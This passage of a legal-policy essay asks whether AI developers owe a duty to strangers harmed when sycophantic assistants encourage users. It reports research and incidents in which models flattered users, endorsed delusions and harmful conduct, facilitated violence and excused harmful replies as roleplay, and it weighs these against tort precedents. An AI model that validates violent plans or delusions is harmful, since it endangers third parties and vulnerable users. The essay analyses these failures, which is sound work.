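It is less clear how much raters favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed comparisons collected by Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and found that raters preferred answers matching the user's beliefs, other things being equal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) re-examined this with a grader that separates warranted agreement from unwarranted, and found that much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable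 one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on rival answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

However, the results were worse for the sort of claim that matters here, invalid claims about morality or the user's dealings with other people. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer to these claims by 23.4 points, but Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer therefore probably has some control over the problem, because it chooses the raters and the question it asks them.

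Developers also use AI models as raters, and the written criteria they give them can carry the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small model trained on criteria for 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test replies, compared with 36.9 per cent when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, and 20 random values had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how strong it usually is.

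A developer may not find sycophancy by reading the training data, so the reliable way to check for it is to test the trained model. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), models learned sycophancy from data that contained no blatant examples of it. Agreement was slightly rarer in the preferred answers (5.93 per cent) than in the rejected ones (6.41 per cent).

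### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on the 28th. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

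OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that stored memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI had used people's approval both to train the model and to check it, and that check was unlikely to reveal a fault that people enjoy.

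The safety tests missed the problem because those that could block a release focused mostly on "direct harms performed by a malicious user". Such tests suit requests for dangerous information, where the danger is visible in the request or the answer. The man in the hypothetical describes a grievance, and a reply that calls him brave contains no instructions for a filter to catch. To recognise the danger, a system has to judge whether his belief is plausible and what he may do about it. OpenAI did test answers about suicide and health, but those tests mainly protect the user.

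Three months before Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, OpenAI published an account of a faulty update, promising to add tests for sycophancy and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. The update was in use for less than a week, so it can't explain months of agreement with Soelberg. The company went back to an earlier GPT-4o, and researchers have found plenty of sycophancy in a version from November 2024.

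### Long conversations and stored memory

A model generates each reply from all the text it receives, including earlier turns of the conversation and any notes about the user that the product has stored. If it agreed with the user about the neighbour in the first week, that agreement may be part of the text it receives in the third.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how stored notes about a user affect 14 models. They gave each model a message that invited unwarranted agreement, with or without a paragraph describing the user. The paragraph raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else made little difference. A long technical conversation lowered the rate slightly, while long personal conversations raised it by about two points, so personal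 content seems to matter more than length. The users were synthetic, and real memory systems may hold patchier information.

Without any stored notes, the rate of unwarranted agreement was 34.2 per cent for users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent for the most open ones. These models are therefore least likely to correct a user like a man who is certain about his neighbour. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked memory profiles to more agreement, but not in every model. Llama 4 Scout showed no increase, perhaps because it was poor at building the profiles.

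*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used real chat logs from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. The researchers had newer models write a fresh reply at each point where the original chatbot had answered. With GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent when the researchers included 350 earlier messages. The model also discouraged violence less often as conversations grew longer. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four points and cut discouragement of harm by about four, with no clear change in how often the model helped with harm.

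### How often models approve of harmful conduct

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison between models and people. It found that the 11 models tested affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

One part of the test used 3,027 requests for personal advice that columnists or Reddit users had already answered. The human advisers endorsed the asker's conduct in 39 per cent of cases, and the models did so 48 per cent more. Judging by the paper's charts, that figure seems to be in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87 per cent. The test also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all chosen because the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

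A further 6,560 statements described potentially harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature. Among replies that clearly approved or disapproved, the models endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time. The median model gave a clear verdict on 1,432 of the statements, so it approved outright in only about a tenth of its replies. Other replies may have approved by implication, for instance by helping without comment.

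Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran the tests between March and August 2025, according to their 2025 preprint of the same study. The newest model tested was GPT-5, and developers have since replaced most of the others.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's conduct as justified or unjustified.

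Participants who received approval were more convinced that they were right, by 25 per cent in the live chats and by 43 and 62 per cent in the imagined disputes. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 10 per cent in the live chats and by 21 and 28 per cent in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 per cent after an approving one. Telling people the reply came from an AI did not weaken the effect. Participants also trusted the approving model more and were more inclined to use it again, which gives developers a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy.

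These are good experiments, but they compare approval with disapproval, with no neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more conciliatory rather than approval making them less so. The researchers deliberately chose fairly mild quarrels and asked about intentions straight afterwards, without checking whether anyone went on to apologise. Reluctance to apologise is also very different from forcing a car off the road.

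### Replies to users who describe violence

Researchers cannot ethically assign people with violent plans to an assistant that approves of them, so most of the evidence on violence comes from past or staged conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The paper's introduction and chart say the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases, but the main text says 17 per cent. The main text may have given the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence by mistake, since the chart lists that rate as 16.7 per cent. Both figures for encouragement are alarming, but neither can be applied to ordinary users, because people joined the study after something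 had gone wrong.

*DelusionEval* shows how newer models respond in similar conversations. For each behaviour in the table, the researchers selected conversations in which the original chatbot had shown that behaviour. Facilitating violence means giving instructions or strategic guidance for it. The figures are percentages of replies.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Facilitated violence | Discouraged violence |
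|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 4.6 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, high reasoning | 19.8 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 14.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 36.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 14.6 | 19.1 |

GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, so developers can greatly reduce the problem. But newer models were not uniformly better, and a model that rarely helps with violence may still do little to discourage it. The large Qwen model facilitated violence in 2.5 per cent of replies but discouraged it in only 5.2 per cent. Its written reasoning often justified harmful replies of various kinds as creative writing or roleplay that complied with safety policies.

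All 18 set-ups that Moore and colleagues tested discouraged self-harm more often than violence. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, discouraged self-harm in 47.4 per cent of replies and violence in 16.0 per cent. The two rates come from different conversations, so the gap is only approximate, but the earlier chat logs show the same pattern, with a rate of 56.4 per cent for self-harm. This pattern suggests that safety training has done more to protect users than to protect the people they might hurt, who would bring the third-party claims.

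The figures on violence are uncertain because they come from only four people's conversations. An AI judge scored the replies, and such judges agree with human raters on about four messages in five. The test may also understate the problem in real products. GPT-4o endorsed delusions in 36.7 per cent of its new replies, compared with 85.4 per cent for the original chatbots, most of which were GPT-4o. The drop is partly because the researchers chose especially bad conversations, but the original products may also have used memory and hidden instructions that the test left out. Developers have since released newer models.

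Assistants have also done badly with direct requests for help, which safety training is supposed to catch. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that in late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten assistants using accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys. The testers ran 18 scenarios. Particle.news' *New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks* reports that the assistants on average helped about 75 per cent of the time and discouraged violence about 12 per cent of the time, and that companies quickly made fixes. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Claude discouraged the user in 76 per cent of its responses. If all ten assistants counted equally, the other nine averaged about 5 per cent. The test measured help rather than endorsement,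 and an assistant can supply information without saying the plan is right.

None of this research measures whether users later commit violence. Very few of the hundreds of millions of people who use assistants attack anyone, so a study would have to follow a very large number of users to detect even a large increase in risk. A model that endorses half of the harmful plans users describe could cause many attacks or hardly any, depending on how often users act on its endorsement.

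### Whether assistants make delusions worse

In March 2026 *The Lancet Psychiatry* published a review by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*. According to a summary by the journalist Rachel Sim, the review warned that chatbots can worsen psychotic symptoms in people with mental illness, although they can also offer companionship and therapeutic conversation. It called for developers to design safeguards with users and clinicians. That is a reasonable response to a plausible danger, but the evidence that assistants cause or worsen delusions is still limited.

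Much of the evidence consists of case reports. Moore and colleagues cite a search of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role, and a detailed report on one patient. She had no history of psychosis, but she had been sleeping badly and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Case reports can show that a chatbot's agreement and a user's delusions occur together, but not how the user would have fared without the chatbot. Doctors are also unlikely to write up patients whom a chatbot calmed down.

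*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs in which chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 per cent of their messages and users did so in 15.3 per cent of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one with no influence from chatbot to user. This is consistent with chatbots feeding delusions, but a worsening illness could produce a similar pattern by changing what the user writes and, through that, how the chatbot replies.

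Simulations give researchers more control. *AI Psychosis* (2026) used simulated users and scored their messages for delusion-related language. In one sample conversation, the assistant gently questioned the user's belief that an imagined café already existed, and the score stayed between 0.42 and 0.47 over four turns. But a simulated user has no illness to worsen, so such tests are better evidence of how the assistant replies than of how its replies affect a patient.

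Controlled experiments on real people's false beliefs mostly suggest that assistants can weaken them. *Just the Facts* (2026) builds on a 2024 study in which talking to an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Its experiments vary the AI's instructions, for example telling it to inform rather than persuade, or to persuade without using evidence. The paper also suggests that part of the original effect may have come from how the researchers measured belief, since participants explained their evidence before giving their first rating. If the effect is real, assistants can weaken false beliefs when developers set them up to do so. The effect may not extend to someone like Soelberg, because psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that do not yield to conflicting evidence.

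## Whether a developer owes a duty to strangers

Suits against developers usually combine a claim of misfeasance, that what the assistant told the user made him more dangerous, with a claim of nonfeasance, that the company should have warned someone or stepped in but did not. Both appear in the litigation over the Florida State shooting. The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a product that "actively assisted and encouraged" the attack. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, the widow suing in *Joshi* argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to let someone know that the police might need to investigate. Courts find a duty of care far more readily for misfeasance, so the outcome can depend on which kind of claim the judge thinks the case is about.

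### Why serving counts as an act

A bar that serves a drunk customer commits misfeasance, because each drink adds to the danger he poses on the road. If the bar refuses to serve him and he drives away and crashes, it is rarely liable, even if a call to the police would have stopped him.

Alcohol law therefore gives much stronger support to a claim that an assistant encouraged a user than to a claim that its developer should have reported him. Even for the first claim, the support is only by analogy. No court or scholar appears to have applied dram shop law to an AI assistant, so a plaintiff would have to argue from general negligence rules and use the alcohol cases to show how courts have applied them to a similar business.

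The assistant in the neighbour hypothetical encouraged the man by calling his plan understandable and brave. The developer could reply that he arrived with the grievance and devised the plan himself, but the fact that a customer arrived wanting to drink does not excuse a bar for serving him when he is drunk. The developer could also say that the assistant merely failed to talk the man out of the plan, which would be a fair description of some other conversations. An assistant that changes the subject when a user describes violence has not obviously made him more dangerous, and the tests by Moore and colleagues suggest that many replies neither help with violence nor discourage it.

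Courts do not treat every omission as nonfeasance. A motorist's failure to brake for a pedestrian is careless driving rather than a failure to rescue. By the same reasoning, a developer whose assistant talks to a man for three weeks without questioning his belief has arguably run the conversation carelessly.

Continuing a conversation after a flag is also an act, since the assistant keeps supplying replies. So is restoring a suspended account, as Doe alleges happened. The complaint Edelson PC filed for her, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), begins with negligent entrustment, the tort of giving something to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to someone who is drunk.

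### The duty not to make a user more dangerous

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law for judges, sets out the distinction in general terms. Section 7 ordinarily imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. A court can make an exception only for a class of cases, and it must state its policy reason. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with another person's misconduct or makes that misconduct possible, as when a driver leaves a taxi unattended with the key in the ignition. Under section 37, a person whose conduct created no risk has no duty to help unless an exception applies, such as a special relationship.

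If a victim can show that the assistant's endorsement made the user more dangerous, the developer owes her a duty by default and must argue for an exemption. If she can show only that the company kept silent, the default is no duty, and she must argue for an exception.

California judges reach a similar position by starting from section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for their own negligence. *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) lists the factors that can justify an exception. A judge considers how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff was injured, how closely the defendant's conduct is connected with the injury, how blameworthy that conduct was, and whether a duty would prevent future harm. The judge also weighs the burden a duty would place on the defendant and the community, and the availability and cost of insurance.

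A court can use these factors to remove a duty, but not to create one for a defendant who merely failed to protect somebody. It must first find a special relationship or some other circumstance that calls for protection, as Justice Kruger explained in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). In that case, former athletes alleged that their coach had sexually abused them and that USA Taekwondo and the US Olympic Committee had failed to protect them. Only the claim against USA Taekwondo survived, according to Justia's summary of the case. British Columbia therefore cannot establish a duty under California law simply by showing that the Tumbler Ridge shooting was foreseeable and that a phone call would have taken little effort.

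For a claim about endorsement, the *Rowland* factors mostly favour a narrow duty. The injuries are certain, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that an over-agreeable model could urge users to act impulsively. A duty could prevent harm, since some models answer violent or deluded users far better than others. The burden depends on how broadly the court defines the duty. A developer loses little if its assistant stops praising plans to hurt people, but a duty covering every sympathetic reply to an angry user could make assistants evasive with millions of people who are only venting. The factor that most helps the developer is the closeness of the connection between the reply and the injury, since the user's own decision to commit a crime comes between them.

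California's most useful precedent on harm done through words is Mosk's opinion in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975). In July 1970 the Los Angeles radio station KHJ broadcast the whereabouts of a disc jockey driving around the city and offered cash to the first listener who reached him and met a condition, such as answering a question. Two teenagers who had missed the prize at one stop followed him towards the next at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another car onto the centre divider, killing its driver. The jury awarded the driver's widow and children $300,000 against the station and one of the teenagers.

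KHJ argued on appeal that it had no special relationship with anyone involved and so no duty to control its listeners. All seven justices rejected the argument. They reasoned that the rule about special relationships protects people who fail to help, whereas KHJ had created the danger by urging young listeners to race. They also rejected its free speech defence, because the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". Mosk cited an earlier Utah case in which an ice cream company threw candy from a parade float and the children who ran for it injured a spectator.

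*Weirum* only partly helps the victims in the neighbour hypothetical. The assistant was answering one man about his plan to force one car off the road, whereas the radio station KHJ was addressing a mass audience and knew nothing about the two drivers. But KHJ had thought up the race that its listeners joined, whereas the man's plan was his own. The justices stressed KHJ's "repeated importuning" and distinguished the station from a department store whose customers hurry to a sale. An assistant that calls a plan understandable once is closer to the store, while one that praises the user's courage night after night is closer to KHJ. KHJ's listeners were also careless rather than malicious, and courts are slower to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime.

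The trial judge also told the jury that anyone who undertakes to direct another person's actions must do so with due care. The justices never decided whether this instruction was correct, because KHJ had asked for a similar one itself. Plaintiffs may be tempted to rely on it because it seems to apply readily to assistants.

In *Garcia*, a chatbot case, federal judge Anne Conway used comparable reasoning to find that the defendants owed a duty sufficient to support a negligence claim. She reasoned that people owe a duty when their conduct puts others in general at foreseeable risk, according to the blog AI Laws. The person who died was the user, but that reasoning does not limit the duty to users. Her ruling should carry some weight in the Florida State cases, although it does not bind the judge hearing them. She had to assume that the allegations were true, and the parties settled before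 she reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*.

### The duty to warn or intervene

Plaintiffs who argue that a company should have alerted someone rely on a special relationship, and their best precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). As Lior recounts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who released him after he promised to avoid her, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists who determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect reasonably identifiable victims. The therapist's relationship with the patient was enough to create this duty, even without a relationship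 with the victim. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 permit therapists to act but do not require it, and four recognise no such duty.

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposes a limited version of the therapist's duty for AI companies. If a company's automated systems flagged a conversation as potentially dangerous, the company might have to restrict the account or, in extreme cases, alert the police or an emergency contact. She argues that this is in one respect easier to justify than the therapist's duty, because norms of confidentiality are weaker for software than for therapy. This is the least convincing part of her case, because weak privacy rules are a poor guide to what people expect when they confide in an assistant, and a user who fears a report can move to another company's product.

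In its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI denies having the special duty of "a psychotherapist whose patient makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person" (quoted by Bot Mutiny). The company filed the motion weeks before the unredacted version became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

This argument has considerable merit. Therapists have professional training, treat a limited number of patients and usually know them well, yet they struggle to predict violence, as Lior acknowledges. A software company's reviewers may know only what a user has typed. Poddar had also named his victim, whereas many users talk about violence without a particular target.

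In the neighbour hypothetical, a duty limited to identifiable victims would probably cover the neighbour, since the man had talked about him for three weeks, but probably not the injured cyclist. Alcohol law has no such limit, and a server owes a duty to anyone the drunk customer might foreseeably injure on the road. The cyclist therefore has a much better chance with a claim about what the assistant said.

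OpenAI's argument about psychotherapists also does not address the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter. If Judge Corley keeps the cases and agrees that OpenAI had no duty to call the police, she will still have to decide whether the company had a duty not to make the shooter more dangerous.

False alarms are the most serious practical objection to a duty to report. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, 100 of whom will attack someone this year, and its software flags 90 per cent of those attackers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The software will flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 harmless people, so fewer than one flagged user in 1,000 is dangerous. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) makes a similar point about the accused gunman's questions. Most people who contemplate suicide never become mass shooters, and someone who asks what would happen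 after a shooting on campus may be afraid of one.

The large number of harmless users is a strong objection to a duty to report every flagged conversation, but a much weaker one once people have read the conversation. OpenAI's staff had already distinguished the Tumbler Ridge shooter from those users when they closed her first account, so the company cannot use the number of harmless users to explain why it did not report her.

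Surveillance is a harder problem, because a duty to search for danger would give companies a reason to examine the private conversations of millions of people. Lior warns that governments might collect and misuse the results. Her limit to flagged conversations reduces that risk, since most developers already run flagging software, but it also gives companies a reason not to look, because a company that flags nothing would have nothing to act on. Ramakrishnan argues more broadly in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that the threat of tort liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, although society relies heavily on them to discover those risks.

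Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness. To do that, they would have to ask what a company should have known as well as what it knew, which would renew the pressure to monitor everyone. A duty about what the assistant says largely avoids this dilemma, because a developer can reduce endorsement by changing how it trains and tests the model, without reading more of its users' conversations. Turning off the flags would also protect the developer less, because the assistant's own replies would still be the alleged wrong.

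Plaintiffs may have another way to establish a duty to intervene. Someone who volunteers to protect others and does it carelessly can be liable, but generally only if this increased the danger or someone relied on the protection. OpenAI chose to review dangerous accounts, and British Columbia alleges that it did not enforce the protections it advertised. But the victims would need to show that somebody relied on those protections, or that the review left people at the school in more danger than if there had been no review.

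### Whether a developer is more like a bar or a private host

A court that found the alcohol cases persuasive could still compare the developer with a private host, whom most states treat leniently. Developers' best argument for that comparison is that they, like a host, do not charge people with free accounts. But KHJ's listeners in *Weirum* paid nothing either. The station, which already had 48 per cent of the teenage audience in Los Angeles, ran the contest to attract more listeners and raise its advertising revenue. The justices held that neither entertainment nor commercial reward could justify such a grave risk. A developer can also profit from free users, through advertising, later subscriptions or training data, so a free account is more like a free drink at a bar than a drink at a friend's house.

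Developers are also better placed than party hosts to monitor what happens and keep an exact count of warning signs. According to Lior, the father in *Gavalas* alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it.

Control over supply is less clear-cut. A developer can close an account, and a court can order it to keep the account closed. In April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep Doe's former partner suspended until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A banned user can still open a second account, as Van Rootselaar did, or go to a competitor, but a drinker can also go to the bar next door, and the first bar is still answerable for what it served. A developer can also keep the conversation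 going but stop the assistant agreeing, much as a bartender can switch a customer to coffee.

A company that publishes a model for other people to run on their own computers cannot read their conversations or close their accounts, so it resembles a distiller more than a bar.

Insurance also favours treating developers as sellers, though less strongly, because insurers have decades of experience pricing the risk that a bar's customer will hurt someone, and hardly any pricing the risk that an assistant's user will. A judge applying *Rowland* would want evidence that developers can buy this cover at a tolerable price.

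### Product liability without a negligence duty

Under strict product liability, a stranger injured by a defect could recover without showing that the developer owed her a duty of care in negligence. The California Supreme Court extended this protection to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), reasoning that buyers have some chance to inspect a product for defects and bystanders ordinarily have none. Doe, whose complaint concerns someone else's use of ChatGPT, relies on the same approach. Edelson PC has pleaded both defective design and failure to warn on her behalf.

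These plaintiffs must first persuade a court that an assistant is a product. Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026) reports that Judge Conway accepted in *Garcia* that a chatbot app may be one. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that a California court decided in *K.G.M. v. Meta* that social media platforms are not products. The jury therefore never considered the product claims, but it found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. Plaintiffs who lose the product argument can therefore still win in negligence, at least if they used the service themselves and their claims do not depend on a duty to strangers.

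Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically viewed software as a service. He cites a 1984 California dispute about taxing programs delivered on punch cards. That case is weak authority for deciding who should pay when an assistant encourages violence, so the question is more open than he suggests.

If ChatGPT is a product, a victim still has to identify a defect, and the obvious candidate is sycophancy. One way to prove that a design is defective is to show that its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a feasible alternative. The evidence would then be much like that in a negligence case, with each side's experts arguing about how the company should have trained and tested the model. The victim would avoid the dispute over duty but would still have to prove that the defect caused her injury.

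Alcohol law does not support the injured person's claim that the product was defective. A bar's whisky is not considered defective for making people drunk, and the bar is at fault because of whom it served and when.

### Which country's law governs Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI wants the courts of British Columbia to hear the Tumbler Ridge cases, partly because much of the evidence about causation is beyond a California court's subpoena power, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). But when Canadian news organisations sued it in Ontario over copyright, OpenAI argued that the alleged conduct had occurred outside Canada and that the court had no jurisdiction, according to RBS's *Ontario court confirms jurisdiction in OpenAI copyright dispute*. The disputes differ enough for both positions to be tenable, but the contrast weakens OpenAI's argument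 that Canada has an interest in judging events that happened there.

A Californian judge can apply Canadian law, so where the cases are heard does not settle whose law applies. In its motions, OpenAI treats the two questions as connected and refers to "significant issues of British Columbia law and public policy", as Weichel reports. If the cases stay in San Francisco, Judge Corley will probably use California's method for choosing between laws. She would ask whether California and British Columbia law differ and whether each place has a real interest in applying its own. If so, she would apply the law of the place whose interest would suffer more if its law were not applied.

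The California Supreme Court adopted that last step in an alcohol case, *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club*. It applied California law to a Nevada club partly because the club had sought customers in California. OpenAI could use this reasoning to argue for British Columbia law, since it supplied ChatGPT to a user there and the harm occurred there. The plaintiffs can answer that California has an interest in how its companies behave, and that British Columbia's government has chosen to sue in California.

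British Columbia law may be less favorable to OpenAI than the company seems to expect. Under it, two Supreme Court of Canada decisions on commercial hosts would be more relevant than any American dram shop statute, although they too would apply to an AI assistant only by analogy. In *Jordan House v. Menow* (1974), hotel staff knew that a regular customer tended to drink too much. They served him until he was drunk, then ejected him at night near a busy highway, where a car hit him as he walked home. The court held the hotel partly liable for his injuries.

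*Stewart v. Pettie* (1995) extended the duty of commercial hosts to other people on the road. The host still won, because the drunk customer left with two sober companions and the staff could reasonably assume that one of them would drive. The judges doubted that serving too much alcohol could by itself make a host liable. They asked whether the host should have taken steps to prevent a foreseeable injury after serving the customer.

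Canadian alcohol law is therefore much closer to the complaint that OpenAI should have called the RCMP. In most American dram shop cases the wrong is selling the alcohol, but in Canada it can include failing to act afterwards. The victims might therefore find it easier to establish a duty to intervene in British Columbia than in California. They could still lose in the same way as the plaintiff in *Stewart* if the court decided that OpenAI had taken reasonable steps by closing the shooter's first account and directing her towards professional help.

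## What harm the developer had to foresee

Whichever country's law applies, a developer can argue that it could not have foreseen what the user would do. Courts consider foreseeability at three stages of a negligence case and mean something different by it each time. A judge deciding whether a duty of care exists asks whether a whole category of conduct, such as serving drunk customers, tends to lead to the kind of harm that occurred. Jurors deciding breach ask what this defendant should have expected in the circumstances, and so how careful it should have been. On proximate cause, they ask whether the injury was the kind whose risk made the conduct careless.

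A harm seems less foreseeable when it is described in more detail. Defendants therefore prefer a detailed description, and they prefer to argue about it at the duty stage, because a win there ends the case before a jury hears it.

### How broadly to describe the harm

The leading California case is the state Supreme Court's *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011). In 2004, a truck driver for the supermarket company Ralphs stopped to eat on the dirt beside a freeway, about 16 feet from the traffic, where a sign allowed only emergency parking. Adelelmo Cabral, driving home from work, veered off the freeway, probably because he was asleep or ill, and died when he hit the trailer. Jurors put 90 per cent of the fault on Cabral and 10 per cent on the truck driver, which reduced his widow's award to $475,298.

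An appeal court overturned the award because it considered such a crash too unlikely to foresee. The California Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the driver's duty did not depend on whether he could have expected a crash at that exact spot. It was enough that cars do leave freeways and hit vehicles stopped beside them. The 16 feet, the sign and the reason Cabral swerved bore on how careless the driver had been. That question was for the jury, so judges should not use such details to deny a duty.

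A court could describe the harm in the neighbour hypothetical broadly, as a user hurting someone, which is foreseeable for any product with hundreds of millions of users. It could also describe the harm narrowly, as a man forcing a particular car off a particular road and hitting a cyclist, which nobody could have predicted. *Cabral* points to a description between these two, such as a user carrying out a violent plan that the assistant had praised. That description identifies both the allegedly careless conduct and the harm that tends to follow from it.

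The developer's best reply is that no third person came between the truck driver's carelessness and Cabral's death. The California Supreme Court itself used this point to distinguish *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), in which a car owner who left her key in the ignition owed no duty to a person injured by the thief who drove off. Later California decisions did find a duty in special circumstances, such as when the vehicle was unusually dangerous. The court said the owner in *Richards* had merely allowed someone to take a car, whereas the truck driver had put a new obstacle beside the road. Supplying only information is closer to what the car owner did, but if the victim can prove that the assistant strengthened the user's resolve, then it added to the danger, as the truck did.

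States differ on how much foreseeability matters in deciding whether a defendant owed a duty. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* leaves foreseeability out of that decision and assigns it to the jury, because small changes in the facts can greatly alter the risk. Oregon courts, by contrast, usually merge duty and breach into a single inquiry into foreseeability and look closely at what the particular defendant knew.

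### Drunk drivers and drunk attackers

Courts that allow claims against bars almost automatically treat drunk driving as foreseeable. The Oregon Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Carpenter* (1977) that a tavern serving a visibly drunk customer can reasonably foresee that he will drive when he leaves. The victim does not have to prove anything about that customer's habits, because many people drive home from bars and alcohol makes nearly all of them drive worse.

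In *Chapman v. Mayfield* (2015), the Oregon Supreme Court refused to treat violence the same way. Carroll Mayfield, a retired man of 67 with no criminal record, drank for several hours at an Eagles lodge, where the staff found him polite and did not know he had a handgun in his vest. A second bar refused to serve him. He then stood in the doorway of a third and fired inside, wounding two people, and could never explain why. The victims relied on two witnesses. A pathologist said that drunk people frequently become violent, and the bartender who had turned Mayfield away said he saw violence in his own bar about once a month. The court held that this evidence described the danger too generally and did not show that the lodge should have known of the danger.

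Washington has a firmer rule. In *Christen v. Lee* (1989), which decided two cases together, a majority of the Washington Supreme Court held that a drunk customer's assault is foreseeable only if his earlier behaviour, that night or before, had given the bar some warning. In one of the cases, a bar had served a 20-year-old whom its waitress called "very drunk". He may have shown the bartender, a friend of his, a switchblade. After leaving, he drove into another car and then stabbed an off-duty patrolman who had followed him. The majority held that showing a knife without making a threat was not a warning. The Washington Court of Appeals was still applying the rule in 2025.

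The table compares cases from the two states by what the staff knew.

| Case | What staff knew before the violence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Chapman v. Mayfield* (Oregon, 2015) | The customer was drunk but polite | Bar not liable |
| *Moore v. Willis* (Oregon, 1988) | Two customers were drunk | Claim dismissed |
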